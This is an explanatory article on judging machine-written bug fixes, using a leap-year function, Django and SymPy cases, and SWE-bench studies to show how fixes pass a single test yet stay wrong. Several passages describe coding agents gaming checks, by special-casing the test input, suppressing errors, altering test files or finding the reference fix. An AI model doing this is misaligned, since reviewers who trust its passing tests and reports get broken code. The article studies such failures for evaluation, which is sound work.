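# Validating machine-written fixes with a single test, and how held-out sibling tests expose wrong ones

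## What a single passing test shows about a fix

Automated program repair uses software to change source code so that a reported fault goes away. Researchers have worked on it for well over a decade, and programmers now encounter it through coding agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can read a code base, edit its files and run commands. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual process in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. The agent explores the code, edits it, runs some checks, and returns a change (a *fix*, or *patch*) with a confident summary. Somebody then has to accept or reject the change.

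When an agent reports that it has fixed a bug, the best evidence is often a single test that failed before the agent started and passes now. The strength of that evidence depends on how many different fixes could have made the test pass.

A *test* is a short piece of code that runs a program under a stated condition and compares the result with an *expected outcome*. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual sources of expected outcomes: an assertion already in the code base, a new test of the requirement, a reference implementation, or a reviewer's judgment. If the expected outcome is wrong, rerunning the test does not help. The *shown test* is the one that the author of a fix, human or machine, can see or run while working.

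### A function that gets February wrong

Here is a faulty function, with a test for the fault.

```python
LENGTHS = [31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31]

def days_in_month(year, month):
    return LENGTHS[month - 1]

def test_february_2024():
    assert days_in_month(2024, 2) == 29
```

The function returns 28 for every February. The requirement is the Gregorian calendar, in which February has 29 days if the year divides by 4, except that a century year must also divide by 400. A user notices that February 2024 came out a day short, and a developer writes the test and hands it to a coding agent. Suppose the agent's fix has this shape, with some condition in place of `LONG`:

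```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2 and LONG:
        return 29
    return LENGTHS[month - 1]
```

Five candidates for that condition:

| Fix | In words | `LONG` | Wrong Februaries, 2001 to 2400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 only in 2024 | `year == 2024` | 96 |
| B | 29 every year | `True` | 303 |
| C | 29 every fourth year | `year % 4 == 0` | 3 |
| D | every fourth year except all century years | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | 1 |
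| E | the full Gregorian rule | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | 0 |

All five functions return 29 for February 2024, so they all pass the test. The test therefore can't distinguish a function that is wrong in 303 years out of 400 from one that is always correct.

All five are *plausible fixes*, the term repair researchers use for fixes that pass every test they were checked against, whether or not they are right. Only E is a *correct fix*, one that meets the requirement in all the conditions the requirement covers. The *reference fix* is the one the project's developers accepted, which evaluators keep for comparison. A correct fix can look different from the reference fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in syntax from the developers' versions. A fix that replaced the table of month lengths with a call to Python's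 calendar module would be as correct as E but share almost no code with it.

### Why a failure settles more than a pass

A fix is correct if the fixed program returns the right result in every condition the requirement covers. A single test checks only one of those conditions.

If f(t) ≠ r(t), the program is wrong for at least one condition in C, so the fix is incorrect no matter how many other tests it passes. If f(t) = r(t), the fix is right at t, but nothing follows logically about the rest of C. The pass rules out only fixes that are wrong at t, so the fix could still be wrong elsewhere in C.

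If we limit the February function to the 400 Februaries from 2001 to 2400 and to answers of 28 or 29, there are 2^400 ways to fill in the answers. The shown test rules out half of them and leaves 2^399, of which one is correct. These counts are not the odds of getting a correct fix, because agents do not draw fixes at random and are much more likely to write E than almost any other function. Wu and colleagues point out that if the candidate fixes stay the same and each must pass every test, extra tests can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds that a patch that passes an entire hidden suite can still behave differently from the reference fix on inputs that no test exercises.

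There is an old slogan that testing can reveal faults but never their absence, and there is a reasonable objection to it. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) observes that in terms of probability the presence and the absence of a fault are tied together, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. A pass ought to count for something, then. It does, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. A correct fix always passes a valid test, so

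P(correct | pass) = P(correct) / P(pass).

Suppose that 40 of 100 fixes are correct, and that 80 pass the test, including all the correct ones. A pass then raises the chance that a fix is correct from 40% to 50%, because the test has ruled out 20 wrong ones. But if an agent keeps editing until the shown test passes and reports only then, every fix that reaches the reviewer has passed. The test may well have helped the agent reach a better fix, but the pass doesn't change the probability that a reported fix is correct or help the reviewer distinguish one reported fix from another.

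Guo and colleagues measured how reliably a failing test and a passing test each judged patches that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote for real issues in Python projects. An independent generator wrote a test for each issue, and the experimenters kept the test only if it failed on the unpatched code because the requested behavior was missing. They then ran it on the patched code. Rejecting a patch that still failed the test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was right only 30% of the time. By their count, about 30% of the patches that changed any code were acceptable to begin with, so a pass seems to have given a reviewer almost no information. The sample is small, since automatic checks of all kinds settled only 36 of 121 cases, and the share of good patches may have been different among those that got a usable test. Still, their conclusion that one passing test cannot establish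 correctness doesn't depend on a large sample.

The logic above implies 100% rather than 82%, but it holds only for a *valid* test, meaning one whose expected outcome follows from the requirement and that runs in a working environment. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* notes that another component of the system may be at fault. The test may also check for something the requirement doesn't specify. For example, a test that looked for a helper function named `is_leap_year` would reject fix E, which is correct but has no such helper. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a generated test for a real issue about a global setting that individual sites should be able to override. The test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix, as a good test should, but it accepts one patch that the benchmark labels incorrect and rejects another that it labels correct. Someone therefore has to check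 that the requirement asks for what the test checks before counting a failure against a fix.

### Tests before and after the fix

A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code. The February test is fail-to-pass because it fails on the original function and passes on E. *StatePortal* (2026) points out that whether a test is fail-to-pass depends on the particular pair of code versions, and that establishing this requires running the test on both, not just reading the patch.

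People and agents easily skip the first of those two runs. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an agent working on a date-formatting routine that mishandles locales. The agent edits the routine, then writes a test that checks that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the buggy code because the bug had nothing to do with return types, so the agent has learned nothing about the bug. In the February example, the equivalent test would check that `days_in_month(2024, 2)` returns an integer.

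A *regression test* checks that behavior that already worked still works. For example, fixes A to E all pass a test that January has 31 days. Even a large suite of such tests, all passing, does not show that the reported bug is fixed. *iFixR* (2019), a repair system that starts from written bug reports, had to rely on regression tests alone, because a test for a new bug may not exist yet when the report comes in. Those tests could only show that a patch did not break behavior developers had already written tests for.

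Two other kinds of test matter for the decision. A *held-out test* is one whose content and results the agent doesn't see until the fix is final. If the agent never reads the test but learns whether it passed and edits again in response, the result has shaped the fix, and Wu and colleagues would no longer count the test as unseen validation. A *sibling test* checks the same requirement as the shown test under a different condition, such as another input, a boundary or another path through the code. For the February function, a test of any other February is a sibling of the shown test, and each of the four wrong fixes fails at least one such sibling.

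### How SWE-bench grades a fix

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known public measure of machine-written fixes, relies on held-out tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the projects had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's test files. They split each one into a test patch and a reference fix, and ran the tests without the fix and then with it. They kept a task only if at least one test went from fail to pass. They also dropped tasks whose tests depended on names the reference fix introduced, because nobody could guess those names from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

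The system under evaluation receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests. When it has submitted its patch, the grader

1. restores the repository to its original state and installs it,
2. applies the developers' test patch and then the submitted patch,
3. runs the tests and compares each result with the recorded list.

In SWE-bench, a patch must pass every fail-to-pass test and every listed pass-to-pass test. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the reference fix, and they serve as regression tests. A missing result counts as a failure. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for agents, adds two precautions to this scheme. It restores the test files before grading, so that a patch cannot succeed by altering the tests, and removes the version history in which an agent might find the reference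 fix.

A patch that gets through all this counts as "resolved", which SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* defines as "The patch made the required tests pass." In the vocabulary above, a resolved patch is plausible with respect to a hidden suite. That is better evidence than passing a test the agent was shown, because the agent could not use the hidden results to adjust its patch. But the hidden suite often has few tests for the bug itself. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, and only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests. If the February bug were a SWE-bench task, its one fail-to-pass test could easily be the one for 2024, and then all five fixes would count as resolved.

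The benchmark has also lost some standing because OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of 500 tasks it had released. OpenAI argues in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that the scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. This objection is about leaked tasks, so the grading procedure is still a sensible example of how to withhold a test.

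### When the only test comes from whoever is fixing the bug

In everyday work there is no hidden test suite. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, note that most open issues come without any test of the behavior they ask for. The developer may write one and give it to the agent, as in the February story, which makes it a shown test from the start. Otherwise the agent writes its own, and several repair systems routinely generate a substitute test from the issue text and the old code.

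The substitute has a weakness that a developer's independent test would not have, because the same reading of the issue produces both the fix and the expected outcome. Suppose a model takes the leap-year rule to be "every fourth year" and writes fix C and a test to match. Even if it adds a second test for the year 2100, it will set the expected outcome to 29, and the wrong fix will pass. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes how this can persist over many rounds when a system revises test and fix together: the system fits the test more closely to what the current fix does and moves the fix toward what the current test accepts, so an error common to both never causes a failure.

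Reading the patch is a natural fallback, but omissions are hard to spot because a patch shows only what the agent changed. When Guo and colleagues gave small and older language models only the patch to review, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted all nine of the incomplete fixes in their trial set, and GPT-4.1 caught about a quarter. Human reviewers may do better, but the study did not test any.

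One case shows how reasonable a wrong patch can look. The issue concerned Django, a Python framework for building websites, and its `isnull` database filter, which should accept only true or false. The agent put a guard in the right place, `self.rhs not in (True, False)`, and added its own test. The guard rejects text values such as `"yes"`, but it accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. The developers' fail-to-pass test, which the agent never saw, still failed and revealed the error. A reviewer at an ordinary company would have had only the guard, the agent's test and the agent's summary.

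## How a wrong fix passes the shown test

The agent's guard for `isnull` passed its own test because that test didn't cover the number 1. Wrong fixes can pass in other ways, each relying on something the test doesn't check. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* lists four, which it uses to create deliberately wrong fixes: suppressing the symptom, special-casing the test's input, fixing only part of the affected code, and substituting a different behavior. A fix can also repair the reported case but break something that used to work.

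A small function is enough to show most of these. A subscription service uses it to find a customer's next billing date:

```python
from datetime import date, timedelta

def add_month(d):
    return d.replace(month=d.month + 1)
```

The function should return the same day of the following month, or the last day of that month if it is too short. It raises a `ValueError` for 31 January, because there is no 31 February, and for every day in December, because there is no month 13.

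### Five ways past a test

Suppose the shown test calls `add_month(date(2023, 1, 31))` and passes as long as no exception occurs. This fix *suppresses the symptom*:

```python
def add_month(d):
    try:
        return d.replace(month=d.month + 1)
    except ValueError:
        return d
```

The test passes, but the function now gives 31 January as the date one month after 31 January. A billing program that relies on it could charge a customer twice in one day, whereas before the fix it would at least have stopped with an error. Suppressing the error this way can pass tests that check only for an exception or a warning. Other fixes of this kind turn the warning off, or catch the exception and raise a different one that the test expects.

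A stricter test would require the answer to be 28 February 2023. A fix can satisfy that by *special-casing the input*:

```python
def add_month(d):
    if d.month == 1 and d.day == 31:
        return date(d.year, 2, 28)
    return d.replace(month=d.month + 1)
```

In 2024 this fix returns 28 February instead of 29 February, and it still crashes on 30 January and 31 March. Fix A for the February function, which returned 29 only in 2024, is a cruder fix of the same kind.

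Real patches often have a similar structure. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined how five models' submissions to SWE-bench Verified handled code that the developers had removed. A language model classified 494 of the 1,703 passing patches (29%) as keeping that code and adding a condition to route around it. In the most common variant, the new condition handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every other input. These patches aren't necessarily wrong, since the old code may be fine for those inputs, but a reviewer should ask whether it is right for everything the condition doesn't catch.

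*SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a real case of *fixing one of several affected places*. Django's admin, the built-in site for managing an application's data, showed Chinese text in JSON fields as escape codes such as `\u4e2d`. One piece of code prepared the text for editable forms, and another prepared it for display elsewhere in the admin. A generated test rendered an editable form and checked that the Chinese characters appeared. Guided by that test, the agent corrected only the form code, while the developers' fix also changed the display code.

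*Substituting a different behavior* works when the test checks only part of the output. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had a printer that left out the brackets around denominators of the form 1/X. In simplified form, `a/(1/b)` came out as `a/1/b`. The first equals *ab* and the second equals *a*/*b*, so the bug changed the mathematics. The developers corrected the type check that decides when to add brackets. A wrong fix in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* leaves that check alone and simplifies the expression first, so that the awkward denominator disappears before printing. Now consider this test:

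```python
assert str(expr) != "a/1/b"
```

The shown test fails on the old code and accepts both fixes, because it rules out only one string. The study calls a fail-to-pass test *lax* if it still accepts many wrong fixes. A test of the printer's exact output rejects the simplification.

The last way is to *repair the case and break something else*:

```python
def add_month(d):
    following = d.replace(day=1) + timedelta(days=32)
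    return following.replace(day=min(d.day, 28))
```

Adding 32 days to the first of any month always lands in the next month, so December now works. The function also correctly turns 31 January 2023 into 28 February, but it returns the 28th for every date later than the 28th. For example, it turns 30 March into 28 April, while the old code gave 30 April. The whole suite still passes if no test covers a date like 30 March.

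### Incomplete fixes and regressions

An older and coarser division of wrong fixes helps in deciding what kind of test could catch them. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, split a program's inputs into those it handles wrongly before the fix and those it handles correctly. A wrong fix can then have either or both of two faults. *Incomplete fixing* means that it repairs only some of the wrongly handled inputs, and *regression introduction* means that it breaks at least one input that used to work.

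Between 2001 and 2400, the original February function was wrong in the 97 leap years and right in the other 303.

- Fix A (29 only in 2024) repairs one leap year and breaks nothing, so it is incomplete.
- Fix B (29 every year) repairs all 97 and breaks all 303. It passes the shown test and is wrong about three times as often as the original bug.
- Fix C (29 every fourth year) repairs all 97 and breaks 2100, 2200 and 2300.
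- Fix D (no century leap years) breaks nothing but misses 2400.

The five routes map onto the division like this:

| Route | What the test leaves unchecked | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the symptom | The answer, once the error has gone | Incomplete fixing |
| Special-casing the input | Other inputs | Incomplete fixing |
| Fixing one of several places | Other paths through the code | Incomplete fixing |
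| Substituting a behavior | The rest of the output | Either, or both |
| Breaking something else | Behavior that already worked | Regression introduction |

Suppression doesn't quite fit Yu and colleagues' assumption that a fix at least repairs the input in the failing test. The `try`/`except` version of `add_month` returns the wrong date for that input, 31 January 2023, but passes because the test doesn't check the returned date.

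Regressions and incomplete fixes need different tests. A test that passes on the old code can reveal a regression, but only one that fails on the old code can reveal an incomplete fix, and someone has to work out that test's expected outcome from the requirement. When Yu and colleagues added automatically generated tests to Nopol, a repair system for Java, the extra tests reduced regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but did very little for incomplete fixes. The generator had no access to the requirement, so it recorded whatever the current program did as the expected outcome. In their example, an `add` function wrongly subtracts when its first argument is 10. The generator would then write a test that expects `add(10, 8)` to be 2, which a correct fix would fail.

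Current agents seem to produce incomplete fixes more often than regressions. Of the 101 defective GPT-5.4 results that Guo and colleagues examined, 76 left out required behavior, 9 caused regressions and 16 changed no code at all. This may be partly because agents can run a project's existing tests and undo their own regressions before they report.

### What happened to django-12308

Ahmed and colleagues use a Django bug to illustrate *test overfitting*, in which a fix passes the tests used during repair but fails held-out tests of the same requirement or of existing behavior. In the ticket *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly*, Gagaro reported that the admin showed the value `{"foo": "bar"}` as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, which is a Python dictionary and isn't valid JSON because of the single quotation marks. Gagaro suggested adding a special case to the function `display_for_field`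 that calls the field's `prepare_value` method, and advised against calling `json.dumps`, Python's standard JSON converter, directly because it would mishandle a case called `InvalidJSONInput`.

Ahmed and colleagues had one system write a fix and another write a test from the issue text and the old code. The first fix failed the generated test. A refinement loop then gave a language model the code, the test and the execution logs, and had it revise until the test went from fail to pass. In outline, the code in their example does this:

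```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

An ordinary value such as `{"foo": "bar"}` is now displayed as valid JSON, which resolves the complaint in the ticket. The refined code passed the generated test but failed other cases in the hidden test. *REDO* (2024), a study of runtime errors in agents' patches, includes a log in which a test for this bug calls `display_for_field` directly with a value, a JSON field and the text to show for an empty field.

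If `json.dumps` can't convert a value, this code displays `empty_value_display`, the placeholder the admin shows when a field holds nothing, so the administrator sees an empty field where there is data. This happens with a dictionary that has a tuple as a key. It also happens with a date in a field that has its own encoder for dates, because the call leaves out the encoder. The `except` clause hides the conversion error, though the rest of the patch does something useful.

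The `InvalidJSONInput` case fails differently. Django uses that class for user input that doesn't parse as JSON. The class is a kind of string, so `json.dumps` raises no error and puts another pair of quotation marks around the input. The ticket had warned against this call, so a reviewer who compared the patch with the ticket could have objected without running anything.

The developers' fix also missed a condition. With the fix, `display_for_field` converted values using a method that turned non-ASCII characters into escape codes. This is the bug with the Chinese text and the two pieces of code, reported in a later Django ticket, *Admin doesn't display properly unicode chars in JSONFields*, which the project classed as a release blocker. A Python dictionary displays Chinese characters legibly, so the accepted fix for the quotation marks probably introduced a regression.

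### When one agent writes both the test and the fix

In the Django example, separate systems wrote the first test and the first fix. When one agent writes both, the test and the fix can share a mistake, as with the leap-year test that checked for 29 days in February 2100. Such a test can also reject a correct fix. In the SymPy case, an agent that thinks the printer should simplify fractions will write a fix that simplifies them and a test that checks for the simplified expression. The developers' fix would fail that test.

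*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured how often the two go wrong together. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote a fix and a test for each of 433 real issues. The researchers counted a test as valid if it was fail-to-pass with the reference fix, and judged the fixes with the developers' hidden tests. Their totals give this breakdown:

| | Valid test | Invalid test |
|---|---|---|
| Fix passed the hidden tests | 233 | 34 |
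| Fix failed the hidden tests | 80 | 86 |

Overall, 38.3% of the fixes were wrong and 27.7% of the tests were invalid. If these errors were independent, both would occur in 0.383 × 0.277, or 10.6%, of cases, but they occurred together in 19.9%. The fix was wrong 72% of the time when the test was invalid, compared with 26% when the test was valid.

The study takes this as a sign that the test and the fix share a misreading of the issue. A simpler explanation is that some issues are hard or badly written, and anyone would get both the test and the fix wrong. Another experiment in the same study suggests that this accounts for some of the effect. Four separate tools wrote tests, and a fixing agent worked on the same issues without seeing the tests. The agent failed 56% of the time where the tool's test was invalid and 32% where it was valid. This gap of 24 percentage points can't come from writing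 the test and the fix in the same run. The gap was 46 points when one agent wrote both, so writing them together probably adds to the problem, though the comparison is rough because the tests came from different tools.

Revision doesn't necessarily help, because models tend to change the code rather than the test. Ahmed and colleagues' refinement loop let the model change the code, the test or both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a passing result in 22 cases, and in 18 of them it changed only the code. If the test was wrong, most of those edits will have moved the code toward the test's mistake.

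Checking that the agent's test is valid would catch only about half of these failures. In 80 of the 166 cases with a wrong fix, the test was a valid fail-to-pass test but too weak to reject that fix.

### Choosing a passing fix from many candidates

Many systems generate a batch of candidate fixes and use a test to choose among them. Agentless, the system that wrote the first fix for the Django bug, generates up to 40 per issue. Choosing among many fixes adds a problem even if the test is valid and the fixes were written without looking at it.

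Suppose a system generates 100 candidate fixes, of which 5 are correct. Those 5 pass the test, but so do 10 of the wrong ones. Although the test rejects 85 of the 95 wrong candidates, 10 of the 15 that remain are wrong, so picking one of them at random gives a wrong fix two times in three.

Generating more candidates doesn't change this. Let *c* be the chance that a candidate is correct and *w* the chance that it is wrong but passes. If a system keeps drawing until something passes, the chance that it ends up with a correct fix is

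P(correct | pass) = c / (c + w),

and the number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. With *c* = 0.05 and *w* = 0.10, one attempt yields a correct fix 5% of the time, a wrong one that passes 10% of the time, and nothing otherwise. With up to ten attempts those figures are 27% and 54%. The system reports success far more often, and two-thirds of its successes are still wrong. A better model helps by changing the ratio: with 60 correct fixes and 10 wrong ones that pass, a random choice is wrong one time in seven.

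Before language models wrote patches, repair researchers already knew that wrong patches could pass the tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied two systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects from eight open-source programs. Both systems built candidate patches by applying fixed transformations to suspicious statements. For 45 of the defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the other 24 there was at most one. Wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP the ratio was only in the tens, which Long and Rinard attribute to its test suite having about ten times as many tests as any other in the study.

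They also found that adding more kinds of transformation to the search made correct patches possible for more defects, but the systems often found fewer of them. Testing the candidates took longer, and a wrong patch that passed was more likely to turn up before the correct one.

SPR and Prophet succeeded because of the order in which they tried candidate patches. Prophet ranked candidates by features it had learned from successful human patches. For 15 of the 19 defects that had a correct patch in its standard search space, the first patch to pass was correct. A system can therefore do better than choosing at random among passing patches, but only with information from outside the test. Today's agents don't work through lists of transformations, and we can't infer much from the 2016 ratios about how often they are wrong. But for them, too, both correct and wrong patches can pass the test.

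Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew at least 200 solutions per problem from language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for a set of short programming exercises. They accepted the solutions that passed the exercises' original tests, then used a much larger hidden set of tests to check which of those were right. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong solutions among those accepted. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many tries they had.

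They then assigned a penalty to each wrong acceptance and calculated the best number of attempts, which was often below ten even ignoring computing time. Easy problems tend to get a correct solution within the first few attempts, so those still without a passing solution are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. If the penalty for a wrong solution exceeds the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts with a weak model can be zero. These were small exercises with tests written by people, so the thresholds may not apply to whole code bases. The limit c / (c + w) applies wherever attempts are independent and the test doesn't distinguish between those that pass.

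An agent that edits, runs the test and edits again is also making repeated attempts, but each one builds on the last and on the test's output, so they aren't independent. The agent may find the real cause of the bug this way, or it may add a condition that matches the test's input.

### Honest mistakes and tailoring to the test

Fix C for the February function returns 29 every fourth year. One programmer might write it because they never learned the rule about century years. Another might know the rule, notice that the test covers only 2024, and write the shortest condition that passes. Because their code would be identical, and a test result depends on the code and the conditions under which it runs, every test, including hidden ones, would have the same result for both.

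The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, makes a similar distinction for coding agents in training. It separates wrong patches that pass because the tests happen to be weak from those that pass because the agent looked for a shortcut, such as altering the tests, finding the original fix online or fitting its code to the tests it could see. To tell them apart, the team examines a record of the commands the agent issued and the files it opened. This record can reveal some shortcuts, such as editing the test file. But if an agent read the test and then wrote `year % 4 == 0`, the record can't show whether it was fitting its code to the test, because reading the test is a normal part of fixing a bug.

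A messy run doesn't prove that the fix is bad, either. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 agent runs that had passed SWE-bench Verified tests and labeled 10.7% of them "Lucky Passes", with blind retries, missing checks or edits made in a confused order. Their score measures how the agent worked, and a patch from a lucky run may well be correct. Ebrahimi and colleagues are similarly careful about the patches that kept old code behind a new condition, describing what the patches do without making claims about why.

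Fix C is wrong in 2100 whether the agent misremembered the calendar or fitted its code to the visible test, so the reason for the error doesn't affect whether to accept the fix. The reason matters more for the next fix, because an agent that misremembered the calendar may be perfectly reliable on an unrelated bug, while one that fits its code to visible tests can do the same with any further test it is allowed to see.

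## How often fixes that pass the shown test fail hidden ones

To count the wrong fixes among those that pass, researchers need held-out tests. Early evaluations often had none and judged patches by the same tests that had guided the repair. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, avoided this by using students' programs from introductory C assignments. Each assignment had two independent test suites, so one could guide the repair and the other could check the result. The instructor wrote one suite without reference to any program's code, and a tool generated the other by looking for inputs that reach every branch of a known-good solution.

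Smith and colleagues found that when programs already passed most of their tests, the repair tools broke tests about as often as they fixed them. This is worrying because a program with a single bug report usually passes most of its tests. Novice programmers' fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. Wu and colleagues add that patches in this experiment did better on held-out tests when the test suite guiding the repair was stronger, and that minimizing patches did not eliminate overfitting.

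In the same year, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined patches that three repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, had reported as successes. Most of these patches did not produce the right outputs for the tests they had supposedly passed, because the scripts that ran the tests had errors. Wu and colleagues describe two of these errors. Some scripts checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output, and for PHP, the patched interpreter helped run the checks on itself.

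Qi and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality, which is enough to pass a test that only checks for a crash. They also built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality, and report that it produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) put the share of wrong patches in the Qi study at 92% to 98%, depending on the tool, and cite a later study of C programs with a range of 73% to 81%.

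### Developers' tests as the hidden tests

Those tools tried small edits until the tests passed. Language models write much better patches, and Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of the problem remained. They used the set-up from the Django example, in which separate systems write the fix and the test, on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then ran the developers' hidden tests and regression tests on the fixes that had passed the machine-written test.

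| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First fixes that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| ...and failed hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passing fixes after refinement | 251 | 198 |
| ...and failed hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |
| Passing fixes with the developers' tests revealed | 223 | 194 |
| ...and broke regression tests | 13 (5.8%) | 22 (11.3%) |

Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the differences between the rows are probably worth more than the levels.

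For Claude, the refinement loop ran for up to 15 rounds on each of the 220 fixes that had failed the generated test, and got 22 to pass. The overall failure rate rose by less than four percentage points, but 14 of those 22 fixes (64%) failed the hidden tests, as did 13 of the 22 that the loop got to pass with GPT-4o (59%). A fix that passed only after revision was therefore more likely to be wrong than right, even when the loop hid the test's text from the model.

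Part of this must be the effect that Stroebl and colleagues found, that the tasks left over after a first attempt are harder. The refinement loop also made some fixes worse. Eight of Claude's refined fixes passed the hidden tests, but one of those tasks already had a correct fix before refinement. Two other fixes passed the hidden tests before refinement and failed them afterwards, so the net gain was 5 tasks out of 220. A reviewer who has the agent's log can check how many revisions it took to pass the shown test, and should be more suspicious of a fix that needed several.

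In the last experiment in the table, the loop worked with the developers' own tests, and the failure rates fell to 5.8% and 11.3%. These rates count only regressions among passing fixes, not incomplete fixes. Because the loop already had the developers' tests for the issue, only the regression tests were held out, so a fix that handled just the cases in the developers' tests counted as a success. Ahmed and colleagues describe the gain in resolved tasks from these better tests as modest, around 3%.

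They also checked whether low *coverage*, here the share of the lines a patch adds or deletes that the generated test runs, could be a warning sign. With Claude, coverage averaged 0.95 for fixes that also passed the developers' tests and 0.9 for overfitted ones. Lower coverage for overfitted fixes makes sense, since a test can't find a mistake in a line it never runs, but a gap of 0.05 is too small to tell which individual fixes are overfitted. The gap between the medians is larger, at 1 for the fixes that passed and "less than 0.8" for the overfitted ones. But if half the overfitted values are below 0.8 and none is above 1, their average has to be below 0.9, so the reported 0.9 must be rounded.

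Full coverage is weak evidence that a fix is correct. The test for February 2024 runs every line of fix B and passes, even though fix B wrongly gives every February 29 days.

### When the agent supplies the test

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, examined logs from two systems that write their own tests, run on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. SWE-agent lets the model choose each step and writes a test only after the patch. Agentless has the model find the fault, write patches and check them in a fixed order. The overfitting rate, measured against the system's own test for the bug, was 17–26% for SWE-agent and 4–5% for Agentless.

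Ceka and colleagues suggest that a fixed workflow checks its patches more reliably, but their denominator allows another explanation. They calculate the rate over all tasks for which the system produced a patch, including those where its own test never passed. A system that rarely gets its own test to pass will therefore have a low rate even if the test is poor.

Ahmed and colleagues' fixes also came from Agentless. Their 50 failures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 with GPT-4o come to 11% and 13% when divided by all 449 tasks instead of by the fixes that passed. The Agentless workflow by itself therefore doesn't account for the 4–5% rate, because its rate is at least twice that when a different system writes the test, although the Claude version and the exact set of tasks also differ.

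Ceka and colleagues also compared issues by the number of fail-to-pass tests in the hidden suite. All five systems in their study resolved significantly fewer issues with two to five such tests than issues with at most one, though the two groups had nearly the same mix of difficulty ratings. The agents never saw these tests, so the extra ones cannot have affected the fixes they wrote. Either the extra tests caught wrong fixes that would have passed a single test, or issues with more tests require more behavior in ways the ratings don't capture. Both explanations are plausible, because the ratings are only rough estimates of how long a developer would need. If the first is even partly right, the hidden failure rates for SWE-bench tasks are too low, because the median task has only one fail-to-pass test.

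Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, graded fixes at an earlier moment. They recorded agents' runs and recovered the code as it stood when the agent first saw its tests pass, which is often well before it submits. They then ran the hidden tests on that code. For 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, they sorted the first pass by what the agent had been testing:

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Fixes that failed the hidden tests |
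|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 28% |
| Other tests in the project | 21% | 40% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 40% |
| Unclear | 22% | 30% |

In the top row, the agent ran the right test file but did not have the hidden tests. The file contained only what was there before the developers added their tests for the issue, plus anything the agent had added. Many of the passes therefore came from regression tests for the right part of the program, and more than a quarter of the fixes were still wrong.

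Further work after the shown test first passed seldom corrected a wrong fix. In mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent, 25–34% of the runs with a passing test had a wrong fix at that point, and only 2–6% went on to correct it. The full SWE-agent corrected more, 7–9%. Asking the model whether it had finished did not help either. When Yang and colleagues asked it, as soon as the test passed, whether it would submit, it answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although 61–72% of the fixes it would have kept working on already passed the hidden tests.

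### When the shown test is an exploit

Reports of security bugs often come with an exploit, an input that crashes the program or lets an attacker do something forbidden. The obvious test for a fix is to rerun the exploit, but this checks only that one particular attack no longer works, and a fix can pass by refusing inputs the program should accept.

Early evidence of the gap appeared in 2015. Qi and colleagues also examined ClearView, which patches running programs so that they survive attacks. They judged that it had successfully patched 9 of 10 vulnerabilities and that at least 4 of those patches were correct.

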